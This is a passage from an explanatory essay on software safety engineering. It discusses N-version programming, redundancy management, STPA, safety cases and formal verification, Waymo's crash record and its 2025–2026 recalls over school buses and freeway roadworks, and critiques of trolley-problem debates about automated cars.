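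Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual and the testing inadequate. They said their own experiment, which used a stricter process, had produced very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which figures existed. They also pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.

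After this exchange, the strict assumption that programs fail independently was untenable, but voting still reduced failures. When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs into threes and combined the outputs by voting, the average failure rate fell from 700 to 40 per million inputs. This roughly 18-fold improvement was substantial, but independent failures would have brought the rate down to about one per million. The students' programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results.

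Littlewood and Strigini give a plausible reason for the shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard and that the next program may fail on it too, even if the programmers never met. A 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, cited by Ashmore and colleagues, found that using different languages made failures more diverse, but that extra versions helped less as the individual programs became more reliable.

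Cai, Lyu and Vouk acknowledge in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the extent of the technique's benefit is still disputed. Testing cannot easily settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

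The cost of writing several versions used to limit N-version programming to a few critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. Versions from one model, or from models trained on much the same code, may not fail any more independently than those written by 27 students.

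Writing more versions of a program does not correct an error in the specification they share. Twenty-seven teams could have followed the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements perfectly, and all of their programs might still have shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

### When redundancy causes the problem

Redundant computers need extra software to compare their outputs, decide which has failed and switch it off. This software can be more complicated than the function it protects.

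In the 1980s NASA and the US military tested an experimental fighter, the AFTI F-16, with three digital flight control computers and a simpler analogue backup. Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, explains that earlier designs had needed four computers to keep working after any two failures. The AFTI F-16 was meant to do this with three, at lower cost. But if one computer failed and the other two disagreed, the software had to work out which was right.

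The designers let the three computers run without a common clock because they feared lightning or electrical interference could disable synchronised computers all at once. As a result, the computers read the sensors at slightly different moments and calculated slightly different commands, and the redundancy management could wrongly classify the differences as a failure. On the 44th flight, each computer classified the others as failed, although no hardware had failed. The analogue backup did not take over because nobody had expected two computers to fail at the same moment, so the pilot flew home on one digital computer.

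Leveson's paper on spacecraft accidents cites Mackall's claim that all the software problems in the flight tests came from redundancy management, and that the control software itself worked perfectly. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, more cautiously attributes most of the in-flight anomalies to oversights in combining separately developed systems, and many of these to unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised computers and the redundancy management. Even by this account, the protection against hardware failures became a major source of problems itself.

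Testing could not easily have covered all these interactions. Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall (1984) noted that the flight control system had so many possible states that it was hard to test and hard for pilots to deal with in the time available.

Redundancy is still worthwhile, because computers and sensors do break, and an aircraft with one flight computer would be far more dangerous. But engineers have to count redundancy management among the things that can go wrong, and keep it simple enough to analyse.

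### What engineers do instead

Test results alone cannot justify enough confidence, so engineers also analyse the design. Popov and colleagues point out that a manufacturer needs grounds for confidence before it puts a large fleet on the road, so those grounds cannot come from the fleet's operation.

Leveson's method for analysing the control loop is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows every controller with its commands and feedback. Finally, they check each command against Leveson and Thomas's four kinds of unsafe command and work backwards to find how each kind could arise.

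Analysts applying STPA to the distance-keeping car would ask why the software might not brake behind a slower vehicle. One possible answer is that the vehicle had left the radar beam in a bend. STPA can find such a problem before anybody writes code, and without assuming that any part breaks. Leveson also includes managers and regulators in the control structure, so an analyst could have flagged Uber's lack of a safety manager as well as its braking rules. However, the method does not estimate the probability of an accident, and its results depend on whether the analysts think of the right circumstances.

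Under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on functional insufficiencies, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Following the standard is evidence of a systematic search, but nobody can count the scenarios it missed. Developers also have to choose and defend their own criterion for when the remaining risk is acceptable.

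UL 4600, a standard for automated products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea is older than automated cars. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that developers must state their claims explicitly, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

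In a safety case, the claim that a car will not hit pedestrians might rest on sub-claims about detecting them at night, braking distance and what happens when a camera fails. An independent assessor can then look for gaps, and the developer has to keep checking the assumptions once the cars are in use. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. A safety case can be complete and well organised but still rely on a false assumption.

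Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or design has a stated property under all the conditions the proof covers. It can therefore rule out an error in far more cases than anyone could test. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they knew of none that had done so yet. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification.

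A proof depends on its domain assumptions. The original seL4 proof, for instance, holds only if the hardware works correctly. For an automated car, engineers could prove that, given a minimum braking force, the planner always leaves enough room to stop behind every vehicle in the process model. That proof would not show that the process model includes every vehicle or that the road is dry.

### Is imperfect software still safer than people?

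Even if nobody can show that driving software is free of dangerous faults, it may hurt fewer people than human drivers do, because it does not drink, text or fall asleep. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presents the argument that allowing imperfect driverless cars on the road could help them improve sooner and save more lives overall. On this view, waiting for near-perfect software would mean more deaths caused by human drivers in the meantime. The piece also describes the risk that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

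The argument depends on how often automated cars crash, and there is now a good deal of evidence about one company, Waymo. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a study of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with no one at the wheel, up to the end of January that year. They compared the crashes that Waymo had reported under federal rules with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

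| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87 to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76 to 98% |
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39 to 99% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. None of the 11 types of crash in the study was significantly more common for Waymo.

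An earlier study by Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re, with colleagues there and at Waymo, used insurance claims, which depend on who was liable. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent. The result was similar when the researchers compared Waymo's cars only with recent models, so newer vehicles do not explain most of the difference.

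The company that operates the cars employed some or all of the researchers in each study, which is a reason for caution, although the crash reports and mileage behind the larger study are public and others can check the calculation. The study's human benchmark is less certain because many minor crashes go unreported to the police. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a different estimate would change the size of the reduction. This matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to leave unreported. For injuries overall, the advantage is too large for such adjustments to remove easily.

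These results cover Waymo's software on the roads where it operated, and are weak evidence about other companies or driving in snow. The cars also share one program, so a single faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day, as the San Francisco power cut did, whereas human drivers make their mistakes largely independently. A good average over past miles gives limited assurance against such a widespread failure.

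The studies do not yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused an average of about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one in four chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars were safer. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, which differ from the city streets where Waymo mostly drove. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

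But a clear answer may not take centuries. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for a fleet only 20 per cent safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would very probably be enough to show that it was lower. The 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 could cover that distance in about two and a half years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. By then, however, Waymo will have changed the software many times, so the result would reflect the company's record over many versions, not the safety of the newest one.

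## Finding and repairing faults in systems already in use

Once Waymo's engineers have a fix for a dangerous fault, the company can install it in every car in about two weeks. An update that contains a new fault can spread it just as fast. Hospitals, power stations and air traffic control also have to keep working while people look for faults in them. Long before there were robotaxis, researchers began studying how they manage this.

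### Latent faults and normal accidents

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied hospital accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain latent faults, because removing them all would cost too much and nobody can tell beforehand which minor ones will matter. A hospital might have a mislabelled drawer, a pump with a confusing display and a nurse at the end of a double shift. Normally somebody notices the wrong drug or the odd reading, and a patient comes to harm only when several such problems coincide. The faults also keep changing, partly because attempts to remove old ones introduce new ones.

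Cook thought these systems stay safe because the people who run them constantly adapt, for example by moving staff to where trouble is building up. A driverless car has nobody on board to do this, so engineers, remote staff and whoever is nearby have to do it instead. Rivers reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a California freeway. It drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

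In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly leads to the next, with little time to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to sort out a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. By calling such a plant's accidents "normal", Perrow meant that they follow from its design, not that they happen often. He warned that extra safety devices can add harmful interactions, and he wanted society to abandon nuclear power.

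A single robotaxi on a city street is complex but usually loosely coupled, because it can stop. A fleet is more tightly coupled if all its cars share one program and one group of remote assistants, as Waymo's cars did when San Francisco lost power.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup staff, and a habit of letting the person who knew most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. In a story that high-reliability researchers often tell, a seaman on a carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to land bases while they searched for it, and the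 seaman received a commendation.

Leveson and three colleagues criticised both schools in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They thought Perrow gave up too early, because engineers can often redesign a system to reduce interactions or allow more time to react. They also thought the Berkeley group drew its lessons from organisations with stable, well-understood technology. In their view, both schools confused reliability with safety and paid too little attention to engineering measures other than redundancy. Letting people on the spot decide can cause accidents if each of them sees only part of the situation. In 1994, two American fighter aircraft shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Several units had adapted their procedures in ways that made sense for each unit but were dangerous in combination.

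The older theories are hard to test. Perrow did not predict how often normal accidents would happen, so a long safe record does not refute him. A high-reliability researcher can explain any accident by saying the organisation was not reliable enough. Leveson's point about stable technology seems the most important for automated cars, because their software keeps changing.

### The update that sent cars past school buses

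In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports. In the incident NHTSA described to Waymo, one of the company's cars came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

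Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report recalls. Its cars have a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The function had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour before a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

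This behaviour was a side effect of a change to another function. It also exposed an error in the specification, because the software could prioritise getting out of a bus's way over staying still for the children.

Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo's own monitoring detected the incident. Engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. A safety committee decided on 30 October to issue a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

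The company filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete. A recall of this kind is mainly a legal record that a safety defect existed and that the manufacturer has corrected or will correct it.

### Incidents after the fix

Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses. GovTech quotes the Austin school district's complaint that one car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district added that the software updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

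On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

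NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

The fix may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas the period afterwards may have been as long as a year, depending on when NHTSA stopped counting. Even if incidents had become a third as frequent, most of them could still have come after the fix. But the figures do show that cars kept passing stopped buses after the fix.

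Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 30 more in the roughly 19 school weeks from the beginning of April to early November. This comparison assumes that police and schools issued citations just as readily in both periods. The lack of citations would also suggest that later changes contributed to the improvement, since the November fix had not stopped the incidents.

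### What the remote assistant did

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, in which a remote assistant gave a car the wrong information. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and no crash occurred.

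The November fix dealt with cars that moved off because they had calculated that they were in the way. According to the preliminary account, a person gave this car a wrong answer and it moved off as a result, so the fix would not have helped. The software still contributed, because it let a single mistaken reply decide whether the car moved. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and nobody has published how many of the other incidents involved remote staff.

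Waymo may therefore have corrected the fault it found without removing the hazard. A car might pass a stopped bus because the software wrongly classifies the bus as waiting for the car to move, because a lorry hides the stop arm, because low sun washes out the flashing lights, or because a remote assistant misreads a video. The danger to a child at the kerb would be much the same in each case, but each cause needs a different repair.

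### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to repair its cars' handling of roadworks several times in 2026. The table's events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from Rivers and from Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Both cite the November recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
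|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars noticed and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
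| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving and issued another recall |

Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The June update therefore improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

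After the incidents in November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent repair. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

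Waymo filed a second recall that day, over how its cars handle junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to wait still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the software has to retain the instruction as well as recognise the gesture. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

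The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, including sixth-generation vehicles that the June recall did not cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that puts the November figure at 3,871. But NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the June recall, gives that number for June.

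Keeping cars off freeways is a crude but dependable remedy, because it removes the situation that triggers the fault, though the fault remains in the software. In terms of Zave and Jackson's formula, Waymo is making a domain assumption true again by choosing where its cars drive. Waymo also used a temporary restriction in its recall over flooded roads, for which NHTSA lists 3,791 vehicles and operational changes made on 20 April. The freeway restriction has the side effect of moving journeys to local streets, where the cars meet more junctions and pedestrians.

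### Why fixes fail or create new faults

Engineers can start only from the cases they know about, and they have to guess which similar cases the same fault affects. In April, the cases Waymo knew about involved planned closures with signs at the ramp. In May, they involved cones beside moving traffic. By November, the company was describing the defect as one that involved closed freeway lanes in general.

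A fix that covers too few situations will miss the next variation, but one that covers too many may cause trouble elsewhere. A car that treats every cone as the start of a closed lane might brake hard on a freeway for a single cone that fell off a lorry. Some variations are also hard to foresee. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that police who weave across a freeway to slow traffic are improvising a temporary rule. Human drivers who have never seen this generally stay behind the police car anyway.

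A fix can also change behaviour in parts of the software that nobody meant to touch, as the August 2025 release did. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 study by Zuoning Yin and colleagues, found that about 15 to 24 per cent of sampled fixes for post-release bugs in large operating systems were incorrect and affected users. The rate for driving software may be quite different, but operating systems, like driving software, have experienced programmers and extensive tests.

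The school bus fix could have side effects too. Cars now prioritise staying stopped for a bus over clearing the way for another vehicle. That is nearly always right, but it might leave a car blocking an ambulance. Waymo's filing does not discuss this case.

Cook warned that changes meant to remove frequent, minor failures can create rare, serious ones. The priority-vehicle function is a good example. It dealt with a common nuisance, robotaxis blocking buses, but after the August release it occasionally sent a car past a bus that children were boarding or leaving.

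Before releasing an update, developers run regression tests, which replay earlier situations to check that the software still handles them correctly. These tests work well for preventing old faults from returning, but they cover only situations that somebody has recorded or thought of. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the August release did not stop the fault from reaching the road.

A test can miss a fault even in a familiar situation. Suppose a recorded scene ends five seconds after the car has stopped for a school bus. The software passes because the car is standing still. If the software would have calculated after eight seconds that the car was blocking the bus, the test ends too early to show it. In a simple replay, the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the test cannot show how they would react if the car behaved differently. A simulation with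 responsive traffic could show those reactions.

After releasing a fix, engineers have to find out whether it worked, which is fairly quick for common faults. Twelve citations in 50 days is about one every four days. By the formula used earlier for test driving, about 13 days without a citation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen, assuming that citations are independent and schools are open. For a fault that very rarely causes a death, the software would probably change again before the fleet had driven far enough to show whether the fix had worked.

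Even when a fault is common, it can be hard to check whether a repair has worked if incidents come in clusters. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes five times on one day in April and seven times on one day in May. There may have been few roadworks of the kind that confused the software between these dates, so several weeks without incidents would have been weak evidence that it had improved. Spacecraft engineers have the same difficulty with requirements they discover only after launch, because the event that revealed the omission may never happen again.

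### One program in every car

In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it corrected all 3,067 within 12 days of starting. One car's mistake can lead to a correction in all the others, including those in cities where the situation has not yet come up. Cruise's recall after the 2023 dragging worked the same way.

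Cars that run the same software also make the same mistakes, as when seven of them drove between the cones in the Bay Area on 18 May.

The most widespread example so far involved office computers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

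Developers can limit such damage with a staged release, in which a few vehicles receive the new software first. For example, if 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day with a new version, they cover 105,000 miles in a week. A fault that causes an incident once in 100,000 miles has about a 65 per cent chance of showing up during that week, but one that causes an incident once in 10 million miles almost certainly will not. If 4,488 cars then have the update, the rarer fault will cause an incident about every 15 days.

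If a new version turns out to be dangerous, the developer can go back to the previous one, but that brings back every fault the new version corrected. Sometimes a quick fix is the better choice, though it leaves less time for testing.

Releasing a fix carefully also keeps the faulty software on the road for longer. Waymo decided on the school bus fix on 30 October 2025, began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The last of the 12 citations was for an incident on 14 November.

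## What debates about machine morality assume about the software

For several years, the best-known question about automated cars was whom a car should kill if it could not avoid killing somebody. The question assumes that the car's software works perfectly. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Smith recalls that journalists, regulators and academics asked him this more than anything else in late 2014. A working group he belonged to briefly listed it among the most significant barriers to full automation.

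### From the trolley to the car

The question grew out of a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, but the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may do this. Foot compared the driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

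Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, so the numbers alone cannot explain the different reactions. Foot's explanation was that the driver will kill somebody either way, whereas the surgeon can let five people die instead of killing one. Philosophers have since invented many variants to test this explanation against others.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets four conditions for a trolley case involving a car. The car must choose one of two actions, and it correctly predicts what each will cause. Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither can satisfy the interests of every party. In a typical case, the car can continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

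The comparison appealed to people partly because software makes the choice deliberate. A human driver has a fraction of a second to react and usually no plan. Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that an automated car follows logic that programmers wrote months or years before the crash.

### What the surveys found

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, used such cases in six online surveys of US residents.

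| Survey | Participants | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Travelling with another person, such as a family member | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a relative, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
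| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal requirement | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of 21 with the law and 59 without it |

Participants wanted other people to buy cars that minimised deaths but preferred a car that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths might increase deaths overall, because people would put off buying a safer kind of car. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the participants were paid volunteers from a website and were guessing whether they would buy a car that was not yet on sale.

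The same three researchers then worked with others on a much larger project, a website called the Moral Machine that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session and chose in each which of two groups an automated car should spare. Each group had one to five characters, such as a doctor, a child or a dog.

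The dilemmas varied nine factors at once, including the number of characters, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. Being young instead of old raised that chance by 49 percentage points. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences between passengers and pedestrians, or between staying on course and swerving, were weak.

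Countries fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan and Indonesia. Visitors from a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster favoured women and physically fit people more strongly than visitors elsewhere. People in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low social status.

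Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues said that policymakers should not treat the results as decisive, and noted that the findings conflict with official guidance in Germany, where an ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age or other personal features in 2017. But LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that three of the researchers soon co-wrote a paper proposing that cars could make ethical decisions by combining people's votes on such dilemmas.

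### What the scenarios take for granted

In the Moral Machine's scenarios, the car's brakes have failed, but everything else works flawlessly. The table compares four assumptions behind such scenarios with what happened in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

| Assumption | What it requires | What happened in a real collision |
|---|---|---|
| The car has detected everyone and classified them correctly | A complete and accurate process model | Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian |
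| Each action has a certain outcome | Exact predictions of movements and injuries | Uber's software predicted that she would stay in the next lane or travel along it |
| The car carries out the manoeuvre it has chosen | Brakes, steering and tyres that respond as planned | Investigators could not tell whether Uber's planned emergency slowdown had begun before the operator took over |
| There is no third option | No gentler action now, and no earlier chance to avoid the dilemma | Cruise's car sped up towards a crosswalk while a pedestrian was walking through its lane |

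The researchers acknowledge these assumptions. Bonnefon and colleagues note that their scenarios "did not feature any uncertainty about decision outcomes". Awad and colleagues say that their software recognised every character, and predicted every death, with 100 per cent certainty. They call this "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable.

A survey has to be simple enough for people to answer. The Moral Machine's factors already produced about 26 million possible dilemmas. Giving each of the two outcomes one of three probabilities would have multiplied that number by nine. Visitors would also have had to compare, say, a 70 per cent chance of killing two adults with a 40 per cent chance of killing three children.

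Philosophers use trolley cases for a different reason, which is that an idealised case can isolate one moral consideration. Keeling compares these cases with the ideal gas law in physics, which describes fairly well how pressure, volume and temperature affect each other, even though no real gas consists of particles that take up no space.

In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could save the crowd by ramming and killing him, or it could brake and let the crowd die. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters too. If the motorcyclist had a 60 per cent chance of stopping by himself, a reader might refuse to ram him for that reason alone, and we could no longer learn anything from the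 case about doing and allowing harm.

Some writers also treat reliability as a separate problem for engineers. LaCroix describes how Uber's software misclassified Herzberg, then writes, "Let's suppose that these problems are surmountable". Goodall assumed nearly perfect cars because he expected critics to say that better sensors would one day prevent every crash and make the ethics unnecessary. He set out to show that even perfect cars would sometimes crash.

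### Goodall on uncertainty

Goodall, who often appears in these debates as an early defender of the ethics of crashing, also objects to the trolley case. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014), he calls it "actually fairly straight-forward" because it involves one decision with known consequences. A real car's software cannot predict exactly what its actions will lead to or what other people will do, and it may misperceive what is in front of the car.

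A self-driving car that took evasive action against every possible threat would itself be a danger. Some drivers approach a stationary queue at high speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they do, sensors in the car ahead cannot distinguish the manoeuvre from the start of a rear-end collision.

Goodall instead treats the ethics of driving as risk management. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room takes on a little risk, and imposes some on oncoming traffic, to make the cyclist safer. Few people would call this a dilemma, but software that makes the same choice millions of times will eventually change who gets hurt.

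### Koopman on distraction

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, says that the trolley problem has distracted attention from more pressing issues, above all how companies decide to put cars on the road. He says this in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion among engineers, computer scientists and a law professor.

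He also doubts that a car could ever apply the Moral Machine's distinctions. If a car gave priority to hospital staff but could recognise them only by their scrubs, staff in ordinary clothes would get no protection, and other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers says learner drivers are taught to slow down before entering a narrow street where something might suddenly appear, which he considers a better answer than choosing the lesser evil. He calls the moment before entering the street an "upstream decision point". A trolley case begins after the last such point, so it cannot show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

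### Holstein on the engineering process

Holstein (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, places the moral choices in the car's development. A manufacturer may save money by fitting cameras instead of lidar, even if cameras make errors more likely in heavy rain. Someone also has to decide how much testing is enough, and whether a car may drive before it has installed the latest update. Any of these decisions could determine whether a pedestrian lives, though none looks like a choice between victims.

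*Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem* (Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2018) describes what a dilemma might look like to real software. Sensors may be unable to count the people in a group and may register only the space it takes up. They also cannot count the passengers in another car. The software would therefore be more likely to face a choice between an object it had identified correctly and one it had misidentified or could not identify.

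### Roff on how cars decide

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that automated cars do not make isolated decisions. She expects them to use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The software assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, chooses an action, observes what happens and revises the probabilities. It tries to maximise its total expected reward over a series of actions, not just the next one.

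The software might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Slowing a little delays the car by a second or two but lets the software observe her again, after which the estimate may be 5 per cent or 80 per cent. A car that plans in this way has many opportunities to avoid a dilemma.

Roff adds that a learning system could handle trolley cases only after training on hundreds or thousands of them, and that engineers would first have to specify the right answers because training can't determine them. She thinks the ethical questions are about how to set the rewards, for example how much a saved minute should count against a slightly higher risk of a crash.

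She was writing about one likely design. Companies have since built driving software in several ways, and her point about rewards applies to most of them. Even when a network learns by imitating human drivers, someone has chosen which drivers it imitates.

### Himmelreich on everyday driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose arguments Keeling presents in order to answer them, doubts that a car in a trolley case would have enough control to choose. A slow car can stop, and a car moving too fast to stop probably can't steer precisely enough to select a victim. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as how hard a car should brake as it approaches a crossing where somebody might step out.

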